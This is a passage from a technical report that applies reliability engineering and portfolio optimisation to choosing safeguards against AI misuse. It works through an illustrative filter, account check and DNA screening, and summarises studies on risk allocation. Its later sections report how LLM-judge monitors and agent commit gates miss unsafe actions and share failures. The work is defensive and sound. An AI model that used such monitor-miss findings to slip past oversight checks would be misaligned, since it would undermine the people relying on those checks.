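| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.04 |
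| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 6 | | 7 | |

Equal apportionment costs $1 million more for the same joint failure probability because, starting from equal targets, tightening layer 1 costs a quarter of what loosening layer 2 saves, as the last column shows.

Using several layers saves far more money than dividing the target well among them. Layer 1 could meet the target alone if it were held to 0.001, but that would cost $100 million. Using all three layers would cost $6 million, or about $12.9 million for a target ten times stricter.

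A risk target implies a price on harm, even if the developer never sets one. At the cheapest split, tightening the target by 1% costs about $20,000 a year. With 10 attempts a year, this prevents 0.0001 harms a year, which works out to $200 million per harm prevented. A developer who thinks a harm costs much more than that should want a stricter target. Equal apportionment implies no single price, because the developer pays $400 million per harm prevented in layer 2 while turning down reductions in layer 1 that would cost $100 million per harm prevented.

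### When one layer gets all the money

The split depends heavily on the shape of the cost curves. If a layer's cost is k/q, each tenfold improvement costs ten times as much as the one before. Suppose instead that each tenfold improvement costs a fixed $1 million in layer 1, $4 million in layer 2 and $2 million in layer 3.

Cutting layer 1's failure probability by a further 1% then always costs the same, however good the layer already is, and less than the same cut in either of the other two layers, so it is never worth switching. The target of 0.001 takes three tenfold improvements, and the cheapest plan is to make all three in layer 1, for $3 million. The other two layers then receive no money and stop no one. Making one tenfold improvement in each layer would also meet the target, but would cost $7 million.

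Money goes to another layer only when layer 1 reaches a limit. If no available technology can get layer 1 below 0.01, the third improvement has to come from layer 3, and the total cost rises to $4 million. Real allocations often run into such limits. *MIL-HDBK-338B* treats allocation as a loop. If engineers can't meet a part's target with current technology, they change the design and divide the target again.

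Even where no limit applies, a designer has good reasons not to put everything into layer 1. One is that the developer would find such a low failure rate hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a layer fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks, a red team must run about 3,000 independent attacks without one succeeding. For 1 in 10, it needs 29. Testing three layers to that standard takes fewer than 90 attacks, although those tests wouldn't show that the layers fail independently.

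Outages are another reason to choose the $4 million plan. Suppose layer 1 is switched off for 1% of attempts, as can happen to a real filter. If it is the only layer, the average failure probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011, eleven times the target. In the $4 million plan, layer 3 still works during the outage, and the average is about 0.002, twice the target. The extra $1 million is a reasonable price for that protection, but the formula can't lead to that choice because the cost curves don't include outages. The designer has to add a rule, such as a cap on how much any one layer may contribute.

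### Buying a second filter

A constant cost per tenfold improvement is plausible. If one filter misses 1 attack in 10 and copies of it fail independently, each extra copy cuts the misses tenfold for the same price.

Deciding how many copies to install, and where, is the redundancy allocation problem. *Exact cost minimization of a series-parallel system* (2012) gives a typical version. For each subsystem, the buyer can choose among several types of component, each with its own price and reliability, and install any number of each within limits. With x_j components of type j, each with reliability r_j, the subsystem fails with probability

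(1 − r_1)^x_1 × (1 − r_2)^x_2 × …

The buyer looks for the cheapest combination that makes the whole system reliable enough. Other versions fix the resources and maximise reliability.

In a formula included in Si and colleagues' review, the benefit of a single duplicate is the existing component's Birnbaum importance times its failure probability times the duplicate's reliability. For the running example's filter, that is 0.099 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00891 per attempt. In theory, a second copy of the current filter reduces risk more than option f, which reduces it by 0.00792.

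The formula assumes that failures are independent. This is plausible for two pumps that wear out at different times, but less so for two filters, because a filter misses an attack due to something in the request or the answer. An identical copy gets the same input and, apart from some randomness, gives the same result, so F stays at 0.1. A different model trained on the same examples does better but probably misses many of the same attacks. To match option f, the second filter would have to catch 80% of the attacks that the first one misses. If it catches half, F falls only to 0.05.

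According to *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems*, reliability engineers usually represent a shared cause of failure as an extra element in series with the duplicates. The group fails at least as often as that element, however many copies the developer buys. A developer adding a second filter should therefore look for one that differs from the first in its training data, its design or the evidence it uses.

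When either of two duplicate filters can block a request, users suffer the false blocks of both, a cost that duplicate pumps don't have. A second filter that added as many false blocks as option f would cost users another $3 million a year. Making the filters more alike reduces this cost, but the second filter then catches fewer of the attacks that the first misses.

The risk also depends on how the developer connects the filters. In the two-stage cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the stronger classifier checks only what the one that uses less computing passes on, so an attack succeeds if either misses it. This series system saves computing but provides no redundancy. A standby filter that switches on when the main one fails wouldn't help much against jailbreaks, because nobody notices the miss that should trigger the switch. It would help with outages, which are easier to detect.

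### Finding the cheapest design when options come in fixed sizes

The condition about 1% cuts applies only to smooth cost curves, but the developer's four options are all-or-nothing. Buying them in order of risk reduction per dollar can therefore lead the developer to spend more than necessary. Suppose the target is 0.0013. The developer buys f, v and a, which lowers the risk to 0.0014, and then has to add b, for a total of $14 million. Options f, v and b would have met the target for $11 million.

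Liu and colleagues built a genetic algorithm around their cost-based measure for problems like this. Such algorithms keep a pool of candidate designs, combine and alter the better ones, and repeat. In tests on systems of various sizes, theirs found the cheapest designs, and did so faster and more reliably than the alternatives they tried. In *A novel importance measure considering multi-constraints* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues took a similar approach to redundancy allocation with several limits at once, such as cost and weight. For an AI developer, the limits might be computing power and delay.

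These improvements in searching should help a buyer with hundreds of interacting options, but a buyer with four doesn't need them. They don't make the estimates of cost and reliability any better, which are the weaker part of the calculation for AI safeguards.

### Splitting an AI risk budget among data, hardware and models

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose dividing an AI system's risk among three components: its datasets, its hardware and its models or algorithms. They define risk as expected harm and write

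total risk ≈ data risk + hardware risk + model risk

Each of the three components has a maximum, and these add up to the total budget. A monitor watches the AI system's inputs and outputs, estimates which component is causing problems, and intervenes. It might withdraw a dataset, limit computing or switch to a safer model.

In Banerjee and Raju's worked example, an assistant gives clinicians an overconfident, unsourced answer about combining two medicines. The monitor rates the data risk at 0.977, far above its limit of 0.3, while the hardware and model risks stay well below their limits. It disables a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can answer confidently. The forecast rating then drops to 0.02. Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration and haven't yet tested the system experimentally. Each rating is the probability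 that a hidden variable exceeds zero, so somebody would have to calibrate the ratings before comparing them with a budget expressed in harm.

Banerjee and Raju's proposal adds up both the risk budgets and the probabilities of breaching them, but only the probabilities can safely be added. If the chance of any breach over ten periods may be at most 3%, an equal split allows each of the three components a 0.1% chance of a breach in each period. This works even if breaches tend to happen together, because the chance of at least one breach is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Banerjee and Raju note that an equal split is easy to apply but may be inefficient, which is the usual objection to equal apportionment.

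Adding up the component risks is less safe, because components can be dangerous in combination. Suppose harm requires a flaw in the data, a flaw in the model and enough computing power to exploit them, each with an independent probability of 0.1. The risk is 0.001, and any division of it among the three is arbitrary, because removing any one would eliminate the whole risk. If each is assigned a third, and the probabilities of the data and model flaws then double, doubling their shares gives a total of 0.00167, but the true risk is 0.004.

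Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this, calling the sum an operational approximation and relying on calibration to absorb interactions into the three shares. Recalibrating would correct the total in the example, but it would also raise the data's share when only the model had changed, so a monitor might restrict the wrong component. They also prove a version of their guarantee in which the total stays below the budget plus ε if interactions add at most ε to the sum. To meet the original target, the developer would have to subtract ε from the component budgets. In the example, ε would have to be at least 0.0023, which is more than the whole additive estimate.

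The three components also fit misuse poorly, because the account check, the vetted accounts and DNA order screening are not data, hardware or models. Banerjee and Raju say that users can add components for deployment and human oversight, but each addition brings more interactions. The monitor accounts for the cost of its interventions, but the budgets are inputs, and the method does not show which component could meet a tight budget at the lowest cost.

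In the running example, an additive risk budget works better when the developer divides it among routes to harm. With f and v in place, the ordinary route lets help through in 0.01 of attempts and the vetted route in 0.002. Their sum, 0.012, is almost exactly the true probability of 0.01198, because both routes rarely work in the same attempt. Within the ordinary route, the failure probabilities of the account check and the filter have to multiply to 0.01. The developer can trade one against the other by comparing what a further 1% cut in each probability costs.

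## Choosing the whole portfolio at once

In the running example, the developer sometimes misses the best portfolio when it buys options one at a time, for instance with a budget of $11 million a year or a risk target of 0.0013. It can avoid this by calculating every possible portfolio's residual risk from the whole fault tree, discarding any portfolio that breaks a constraint, and picking the best of the rest. Decision analysts call this portfolio optimisation. Four options make only 16 portfolios, few enough to check by hand, but the approach also works for longer lists with an efficient search.

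### The choice as an optimisation problem

Each option gets a variable z that equals 1 if the developer buys the option and 0 if it doesn't. With the example's illustrative figures, the failure probabilities are

F = 0.1 − 0.08z_f, A = 0.5 − 0.25z_a, V = 0.01 − 0.008z_v, B = 0.2 − 0.1z_b

and the developer's problem is to

minimise Q = B × [1 − (1 − A × F) × (1 − V)], subject to 4z_f + 3z_a + z_v + 6z_b ≤ budget

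Because Q comes from the whole tree, it already includes every interaction between the options.

A budget is rarely the only constraint. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2019), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios*, also allow for options that exclude each other, options that the buyer must include, and limits on the probability of particular failures. For the developer, such rules might look like this:

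| Rule | Constraint |
| --- | --- |
| Buy at most one of two versions of the filter, f and g | z_f + z_g ≤ 1 |
| Buy identity verification, hardened vetted accounts or both | z_a + z_v ≥ 1 |
| Buy options i and j together or not at all | z_i − z_j = 0 |
| Keep the probability of a compromised vetted account at or below 0.005 | V ≤ 0.005 |

Exclusive options can also represent purchases that work unusually well together, like the calibration test and the sensor in the nuclear airlock example. The buyer lists the test alone, the sensor alone and the pair as three options, each with its own price and effect, and allows at most one to be chosen.

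A limit on one part of a system can make the whole system less safe. With a budget of $4 million and no other limits, the developer's best purchase is f, which leaves a risk of 0.00398. If V can't exceed 0.005, the developer has to buy v, and the best use of the remaining $3 million is to buy a. The risk is then 0.00539, about a third higher. The limit may still make sense if a compromised vetted account is dangerous in ways that the tree leaves out, but whoever sets it should solve the problem with and without it to see how much risk it adds.

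### Searching without checking everything

Mancuso and colleagues use an implicit enumeration algorithm, which covers every possible portfolio but skips whole groups that can't satisfy the constraints. It works as follows:

1. Put the options in some order and start with the empty portfolio. If the constraints allow buying nothing, record that as the best portfolio so far.
2. Add the next option in the order. If the new portfolio satisfies the constraints and no recorded portfolio beats it, record it and delete any that it beats.
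3. Check whether the new portfolio breaks a constraint that later options couldn't repair. If it does, skip every portfolio that would add more options to it. Otherwise, return to step 2.
4. After a skip, or at the end of the order, remove the option added last and continue with the one after it. If there is none after it, remove another.
5. Stop when there is nothing left to remove.

The check in step 3 depends on the type of constraint. The algorithm discards a portfolio that exceeds the budget, because adding more options can't bring the cost back down. If a rule requires at least one of two options, the algorithm keeps a portfolio that has neither as long as it still has one of them left to consider.

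With a budget of 8 and the order b, f, a, v, the search goes like this:

| Portfolio | Cost | Residual risk | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0.0119 | Best so far |
| b | 6 | 0.00595 | New best |
| b, f | 10 | | Over budget, so skip all additions to it |
| b, a | 9 | | Over budget, so skip all additions to it |
| b, v | 7 | 0.00519 | New best |
| f | 4 | 0.00398 | New best |
| f, a | 7 | 0.00299 | New best |
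| f, a, v | 8 | 0.00140 | New best |
| f, v | 5 | 0.00240 | No improvement |
| a | 3 | 0.00695 | No improvement |
| a, v | 4 | 0.00539 | No improvement |
| v | 1 | 0.0104 | No improvement |

The search visits 12 portfolios and skips four. If b came last in the order instead of first, the search would visit all 16, because it would test whether b is affordable only at the end of each branch. Putting expensive options first therefore helps. The algorithm still calculates the risk of every affordable portfolio, so only the constraints reduce its work. With an unlimited budget and no other rules, it would have to check every portfolio.

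### The efficient portfolios in the example

A portfolio is efficient if no other is safer without costing more, or cheaper without being less safe. The developer can find all the efficient portfolios by repeating the search at every budget. The last column compares each portfolio with the one in the row above, assuming 10 attempts a year. All figures are illustrative.

| Portfolio | Cost, $ million a year | Residual risk | Cost per further harm prevented, $ million |
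| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0.0119 | |
| v | 1 | 0.0104 | 66 |
| a | 3 | 0.00695 | 58 |
| f | 4 | 0.00398 | 34 |
| f, v | 5 | 0.00240 | 63 |
| f, a, v | 8 | 0.00140 | 301 |
| f, b, v | 11 | 0.00120 | 1,500 |
| f, a, b, v | 14 | 0.00070 | 601 |

The other eight portfolios are the wrong choice at any budget and for any value of harm. For example, the stronger external bottleneck alone costs 6 and leaves a risk of 0.00595, while the stricter filter costs 4 and leaves a risk of 0.00398.

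A developer with a fixed budget takes the last row it can afford, and one with a risk target takes the first row that meets it. With a budget of $10 million, the developer should buy f, a and v and keep the other $2 million, since no portfolio costing $9 million or $10 million is safer. The table also shows when it is worth asking for more money. Raising the budget from $4 million to $5 million cuts the remaining risk by 40%, but raising it from $8 million to $11 million cuts it by only 14%.

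A developer without a fixed budget can choose a portfolio by putting a value on preventing a harm. If that value is below about $51 million, the developer should buy nothing. Between $51 million and $63 million it should buy f, then f and v up to $301 million, then f, a and v up to about $858 million, and all four above that. The portfolios v, a and f, b, v are efficient but are not the best choice at any value, so they make sense only if a budget or target rules out something better. That is why the last column goes up and down instead of rising steadily.

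The efficient portfolios don't build on one another, which matters if purchases are hard to reverse. Suppose the developer has a budget of 3 this year and 5 next year. Identity verification is the best purchase this year, but if it comes with a two-year contract, the best affordable addition next year is v, which brings the risk to 0.00539. If the developer instead buys only v this year, it can add f next year and reach 0.00240. Buying v first means a higher risk in the first year, 0.0104 instead of 0.00695. The total risk over the two years is also slightly higher (0.0128 against 0.0123), so buying v first is better only if the developer expects to keep the safeguards for longer.

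### The core index

An efficient list can be too long to read row by row. Mancuso and colleagues summarise it with the core index, a measure from earlier work on project selection:

core index of an option = efficient portfolios that include it / all efficient portfolios

The buyer can immediately approve any option with a core index of 1, because it is in every efficient portfolio, and drop any option with an index of 0, because it is in none. Only options with an index between 0 and 1 need more thought.

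In the running example, f and v are each in five of the eight efficient portfolios, a is in three and b is in two. These scores of 5/8, 3/8 and 2/8 aren't probabilities that an option is worth buying, because some of these portfolios are for budgets the developer may never have. It is more useful to know the budgets at which each option is worth buying. The stricter filter is in the best portfolio at every budget of $4 million or more, and hardened vetted accounts are in it at every budget of $5 million or more. A developer sure of getting at least $5 million can therefore order both before knowing the exact budget.

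If the budget is fixed and only one kind of risk counts, one portfolio is normally best, so every core index is 1 or 0. The index is more informative when several risks count, as in Mancuso and colleagues' case study. They modelled a 2006 accident at a factory in Bellwood, Illinois, where flammable vapour overflowed from a heated mixing tank and ignited, killing one person and injuring two. The vapour could ignite immediately or later, so they calculated the expected severity at several moments. They called a portfolio efficient if no other affordable portfolio was at least as good at every moment and better at at least one.

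With 18 possible measures, illustrative costs and a budget of €600,000, three portfolios were efficient. All three included the same five measures, among them a quick-response sprinkler and condition monitoring for the ventilation fan's belt. They differed only in the gas sensor for the alarm and in the measure for one valve. One portfolio was the best at every moment except the first, when its expected severity was 0.13% and 0.45% higher than that of the other two, so it is the easy choice unless such small differences matter.

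Each of the three gas sensors had a core index of a third, yet every efficient portfolio included one of them. An option can therefore score low because it has close substitutes, even if the buyer needs one of the group. If the developer listed five similar filters, all five might score poorly even though any sensible portfolio needed a filter.

The core index can also show which choices stay the same despite uncertainty about the probabilities. In the bachelor's thesis *Optimal Risk Reduction Portfolios in Fault Tree Analysis*, Losoi (2013) studied a system that removes leftover heat from a nuclear reactor. There was enough money to duplicate 10 of its 31 components. Losoi drew the failure probabilities at random from plausible ranges 4,000 times and found the best portfolio for each draw. This produced 97 different portfolios, but four components were in all of them and 13 were in none,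 so the uncertainty affected the decision about only 14 components. In *Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities*, Toppila and Salo (2017) also warn that the best portfolio can be sensitive to such uncertainty. *Choosing Portfolios of Reinforcement Actions for Distribution Grids Based on Partial Information*, by de la Barra, Salo and Pourakbari Kasmaei, uses the same general approach to decide how to strengthen electricity grids.

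The running example has one such sensitive choice. If V is actually 0.03 and option v still cuts it by 80%, the best portfolio for a budget of 4 is a and v, which leaves a risk of 0.00617, compared with 0.00794 for f alone. With a budget of 5, f and v remain the best choice.

### Comparison with importance measures

With a budget of 8, a developer who follows Fussell-Vesely importance buys b and then v, just as with a budget of 7. This leaves a residual risk of 0.0052, 3.7 times the 0.00140 that f, a and v would have left.

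Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, made the same kind of comparison for the airlock of a Canadian-designed CANDU nuclear plant. The airlock keeps the pressure inside the reactor vault lower than outside so that contaminants don't escape. The top event is a failure to maintain this pressure boundary. Nine basic failures can contribute to it, involving the pressure equaliser valve, the doors, the seals, the gearbox, the pipes and the tank.

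Mancuso and colleagues converted the airlock's fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities for every combination of the events that feed into it. An AND gate becomes a table of zeros and ones, but a Bayesian network also allows probabilities in between. An event can also have more than two states, so a pipe can have no leak, a minor leak or a major one. Each safety action changes some of these probabilities and has a yearly cost. The algorithm finds the portfolio with the lowest probability of airlock failure at each budget. At different cost levels, these portfolios left considerably less risk than portfolios selected by importance measures.

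A presentation of the study by Mancuso and colleagues shows where importance measures fall short. In each round, an expert chooses an action against the failure with the highest risk reduction worth. In the airlock, every round left a question open:

| Round | Failure with the highest score | Question left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Valve | Two actions are available. Which is better? |
| 2 | Tank | The only action is very expensive. Would several cheap actions elsewhere do more? |
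| 3 | Valve and door | The budget is limited. Which should come first? |
| 4 | Valve | Would a second action on the valve have the same effect as it would alone? |

The expert has to answer each question by judgement, and each answer affects the later rounds. Portfolio optimisation answers the first three questions by comparing the total risk of every affordable combination. It answers the last one only if someone has estimated the joint effect of the two valve actions and entered the pair as an option.

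The size of the advantage depends on which method the optimisation is compared with. Most of the shortfall in the running example comes from ignoring cost, and a developer can fix that without optimising. Greedy selection also finds f, a and v at a budget of 8.

Importance measures do much better when cost hardly matters. In Losoi's reactor system, every duplicate component cost the same, and the best buying order roughly followed Fussell-Vesely importance. Losoi assumed that a tenth of failures would disable both copies, so a duplicate cut a component's failure probability by about 85–90%. That is close to the perfect fix that Fussell-Vesely importance assumes. AI safeguards rarely resemble this case, because their prices differ a lot and some only halve a failure probability.

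### Cybersecurity measures for smart meters

Smart electricity meters let a power company disconnect customers remotely, so an attacker who takes control of the meters could cause a blackout. Żebrowski, Couce-Vieira and Mancuso apply portfolio optimisation to this danger in *A Bayesian Framework for the Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Cyber Threats*. They criticise the industry for ranking attack scenarios by likelihood and impact scores, a practice many other organisations share.

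Their main objection is that the scenarios overlap. In one, attackers send false disconnect messages to meters. In another, they study how the meters work and use that knowledge to control many at once. Both can involve stealing the credentials for the disconnect function, so a measure that protects the credentials helps against both. Żebrowski and colleagues therefore merge the attack trees into one Bayesian network and link each of 22 possible security measures to the steps it would make harder.

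They also keep different kinds of damage separate, such as financial losses and danger to the public, because a single total would hide the trade-offs between them. A portfolio is efficient if no other affordable portfolio does at least as well on every kind of damage and better on at least one. Minimising expected damage can still leave a small chance of disaster, so they also limit that chance. In their example, the probability of disconnecting 50 megawatts or more must stay below about 0.5%.

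*Risk-based Selection of Mitigation Strategies for Cybersecurity of Electric Power Systems* (2019), an earlier paper on the same case, uses illustrative probabilities and costs. Spending more than about $400,000 barely reduced risk further. With a budget of $500,000, three measures were in half of the efficient portfolios, and each of the other 19 was in all or none. The company could therefore limit its discussion to those three. The model treats the attack probabilities as fixed, although real attackers may respond to defences.

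Merging trees would also be useful for AI developers, because one safeguard can help against several harms. Identity verification might keep out people planning cyberattacks as well as people seeking pathogens. If the developer assesses each harm separately, verification may look too expensive every time, even if its combined benefit justifies its $3 million cost.

### When there are too many portfolios

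Each extra measure doubles the number of portfolios. The Bellwood case had 18 measures and about 262,000 portfolios, and the search took about a minute on a laptop. The smart meter case had 22 measures and 4.2 million portfolios, and the search took about an hour. Both research teams put the practical limit at around 40 measures, which is about a trillion portfolios.

That limit looks optimistic unless the budget and other constraints let the algorithm skip nearly all the possible portfolios. If the time kept doubling with every measure beyond 22, a search with 40 measures would take about 30 years.

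Mancuso and colleagues suggest dividing a larger problem into subsystems and solving each separately. This works best if no option affects more than one subsystem. The developer could treat the ordinary and vetted routes separately, but it would still have to divide the budget between them, and option b affects both. Żebrowski and colleagues suggest genetic algorithms, which are faster but only approximate the efficient list.

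Losoi's method can solve larger problems exactly by turning the choice into a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of problem that fast commercial software can solve. Such a programme can include yes-or-no variables but otherwise allows only sums, and the probability of a cut set is a product. Losoi gets around this by building up the product one factor at a time.

For the ordinary route in the running example, the first factor is q1 = 0.2 − 0.1z_b, the failure probability of the external bottleneck. The next step multiplies it by the account check's failure probability, so q2 should equal 0.5q1 without identity verification and 0.25q1 with it. Two pairs of limits force q2 to take the right value:

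0.5q1 − z_a ≤ q2 ≤ 0.5q1 + z_a

0.25q1 − (1 − z_a) ≤ q2 ≤ 0.25q1 + (1 − z_a)

If z_a is 0, the upper line forces q2 = 0.5q1, and the lower line allows such a wide range that it has no effect. If z_a is 1, the lower line determines q2 and the upper line has no effect. The filter's factor works the same way. The software then minimises the sum of the cut set probabilities, which, as before, slightly overstates the risk.

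The reactor system had 31 components, 147 minimal cut sets and more than two billion possible portfolios. Finding the best portfolio for all 32 budget levels took about seven seconds, so the 40-measure limit applies to one search method, not to exact optimisation in general.

However, Losoi found that the software could round very small probabilities to zero and give wrong answers, though rescaling the numbers reduced this problem. The software can also stop before proving that its answer is the best. It reports how far from the best the answer could be. This gap was zero for the vast majority of Losoi's problems but 62% in the worst case, so a buyer should check it before relying on the result.

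### Showing decision makers whole portfolios

Somebody still has to choose from the efficient list, and people are poor at combining separate risks in their heads. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 people in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, any of which could end humanity. The aim was to minimise the chance that any of them happened, which means maximising the product of the three survival probabilities:

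(s_1 + a_1v_1) × (s_2 + a_2v_2) × (s_3 + a_3v_3)

Here s is the chance of surviving a disaster without any spending, v is the share of the budget spent on that disaster, and a is the improvement from spending the whole budget on it.

A little extra money for one disaster raises the product by a proportion that depends on 1 / (s/a + v). The best strategy is therefore to spend on the disaster with the lowest s/a until its s/a + v equals the next lowest s/a, then divide further money between those two, and so on. Suppose the survival probabilities for three disasters are 20%, 45% and 60%, and that spending the whole budget on one disaster would raise its probability by 40, 50 or 30 percentage points respectively. The ratios s/a are 0.5, 0.9 and 2. The best plan gives 70% of the money to the first disaster, 30% to the second and none to the third. It raises the overall chance of survival from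 5.4% to 17.3%, compared with 14.4% for an even split.

On average, participants divided the money too evenly. They rightly spent more on preventing disasters where money helped more, but they didn't spend enough on those with a low chance of survival. Elga and colleagues tried describing the projects in terms of survival instead of disaster, and stating the factor by which full funding would multiply each survival probability. Neither change helped. With the second wording, 59% of participants failed a check of whether they were following the task, compared with about a third for the other versions.

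*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports a similar pattern in a repeated game, where players could lose all their winnings at once. They spent too much on reducing small risks and too little on larger ones.

Elga and colleagues conclude that showing decision makers complete allocations, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, may be better than listing projects separately. People would then compare totals without having to combine the risks themselves. The inference is reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it, because every version asked people to divide the money among separate projects. The participants were also members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want the results replicated with policymakers.

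The mistake in the experiment matters less when all the risks are small. Elga accepted this point in an online discussion of the paper, giving an example in which the chances of surviving two disasters are 90% and 99%. A small improvement to the first chance is then worth only 10% more than the same improvement to the second. In the running example, the ordinary route stays closed in 95% of attempts and the vetted route in 99%, so a small improvement to the ordinary route is worth about 4% more than the same improvement to the vetted route.

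Safeguards on the same route interact much more strongly. If a committee saw the developer's four options separately, each with its own reduction in risk, it could add the reductions and get a total larger than the entire risk. Listing the eight efficient portfolios instead takes only a few more lines, and the committee doesn't have to add the reductions itself.

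## Testing the choice against shared failures and adaptive misusers

The efficient portfolios in the running example come from a tree in which the barriers fail independently and misusers don't react to the defences. Both assumptions make some portfolios look better than they are. Before paying for anything, the developer should change each assumption and check whether its chosen portfolio is still the best.

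### A failure that two barriers share

Suppose that in 1% of attempts something defeats the account check and the filter together, whatever the developer has bought. A faulty software release that switches both off would do it. This shared cause, C, enters the tree as another way to get help:

harm = B AND ((A AND F) OR V OR C)

If C is independent of the other failures, the risk per attempt is

Q = B × [1 − (1 − A × F) × (1 − V) × (1 − 0.01)]

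With no new safeguards, the risk rises only from 0.0119 to 0.0138. The effect on the better portfolios is much larger. All figures are illustrative.

| Portfolio | Cost, $ million a year | Residual risk without C | Residual risk with C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f, v | 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0044 |
| f, a, v | 8 | 0.0014 | 0.0034 |
| f, b | 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 |
| f, b, v | 11 | 0.0012 | 0.0022 |
| f, a, b, v | 14 | 0.0007 | 0.0017 |

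The stricter filter and the stronger external bottleneck (f, b) now beat f, a, v, which they did not before. The portfolio f, b, v is now 35% safer than f, a, v, up from 14%. With f in place, identity verification halves the chance that the two barriers fail separately, from 0.01 to 0.005, but does nothing about the 1% of attempts in which they fail together. Option b also works against those attempts, because DNA order screening doesn't depend on the developer's software.

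The change also matters to a developer who chooses by the dollar value of preventing a harm. The portfolio f, b, v, which was not the best choice at any value without C, is now the best between about $274 million and $607 million per harm, and f, a, v is never the best. The portfolio f, b overtakes f, a, v once C exceeds about 0.6%, so C can matter even below 1%.

C accounts for only 14% of the risk before the developer buys anything, so an analyst could easily leave it out, but it accounts for 59% after the developer buys f, a and v.

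Independence is therefore worth paying for. If the developer already has f and v, halving C to 0.005 would lower the risk to 0.0034, the same level that adding identity verification would achieve for $3 million. A developer willing to pay that for identity verification should be willing to pay as much to separate f and v, for instance by running them on different systems and ensuring that no single release can disable both.

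### How independent real checks are

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the chance of every safeguard failing at once depends on whether the failures are independent. If ten layers each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently, and 1 in 10 if they always fail together. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often. Their comparison of seven alignment techniques tentatively found many shared weaknesses, but it was theoretical and used no measured failure rates.

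Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such rates for checks on the actions of AI agents, using 560 actions that the checks should have stopped. Some of the checks were language models acting as judges, and one was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched text patterns. If an action passed on to a human counts as caught, two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed more on their own, 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, about what independence predicts.

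Reliability engineers describe such overlap with the beta factor, the probability that whatever defeats one component also defeats the others. It was roughly a half for the two judges, since 29 of each judge's 59 misses were shared.

These results help estimate the value of a second filter in the running example. A second judge caught about half of what the first one missed, which would lower F from 0.1 to about 0.05. The rules caught 52 of 59, which would lower it to about 0.012, better than the stricter filter's 0.02. But the developer shouldn't count on 0.012. The rules missed 53% of the actions they should have stopped in a field they weren't written for. Also, nobody in the experiment was adapting to the checks, and there were too few joint misses to establish independence.

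Yang also tried improving one layer by itself. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's own misses by 20% under a stricter count, but they caught nothing that got past the existing rules and any three of the judges. The upgrade was therefore worth nothing to this buyer, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise the 20%.

### Why a priority list can't diversify

Correlation can also affect the benefits of safeguards. Two common pieces of advice are to choose the set of activities with the greatest total benefit and to rank activities and fund them from the top down. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, points out that funding by rank doesn't achieve the greatest total benefit when the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated. Each score describes only one activity, so it can't show whether that activity would reduce risk less than expected at the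 same time as another.

In an invented example, three options have the same price and the budget covers two. X and Y each remove 40% of the original risk if a certain detection technique keeps working, and nothing if it fails. The probability that it keeps working is 0.6. Z removes 40% with probability 0.5, independently of that technique. The expected reductions are 24, 24 and 20 percentage points, so ranking by expected reduction selects X and Y. That pair has a 40% chance of achieving nothing. X and Z have only a 20% chance of achieving nothing, but their expected reduction is 44 points instead of 48.

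A developer who cares only about the expected number of harms should still buy X and Y. Cox's argument applies to buyers who would give up some expected benefit to avoid a very bad result, such as a regulator who can't let risk exceed a ceiling. When the barriers are on the same route, correlation hurts both kinds of buyer because it also raises the expected number of harms.

### An experiment with portfolios of checks

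*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the value of independent evidence. AI agents proposed changes to computer systems, such as restarting a job or altering access rights, and a gate approved each change, blocked it or passed it to a person. The benchmark had 2,880 scenarios built from 48 kinds of task, and in most of them some information was outdated or incomplete.

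In one part of the experiment, every gate had two checks that both had to approve. The second check used either the same language model as the first or a different one, and read either the same data source or an independent one. The table shows how many unsafe proposals got through.

| Second check | Same source | Independent source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

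Changing the source helped far more than changing the model, because two different models that read the same stale record tend to make the same mistake. The independent source helped less when it was also out of date. In scenarios where every source had degraded, even the best combination approved 41% of unsafe proposals.

Zheng and colleagues then built a controller that used only what an operator could see, such as the age of the data, to choose among 37 combinations of checks. A check on the original source cost 1 unit, an exact test of some of the safety conditions 2, an independent source 3, and a human decision 10. The unsafe rates below are shares of all scenarios, so they are lower than those above.

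| Gate | Unsafe changes | Tasks handled safely without a person | Cost per scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0 |
| Vote of two models, same source | 27.8% | 40.6% | 2.00 |
| Portfolio on the vote's budget | 12.7% | 51.7% | 1.99 |
| One model, independent source | 16.5% | 45.6% | 3.00 |
| Portfolio on the independent source's budget | 5.7% | 45.3% | 3.37 |

With the same budget as the vote, the portfolio more than halved the unsafe rate and completed more tasks. This comparison is slightly biased towards the portfolio, because Zheng and colleagues matched the budgets on training tasks and the portfolio cost more on the test. The portfolio also sent 17% of scenarios to people, who Zheng and colleagues assumed never make mistakes.

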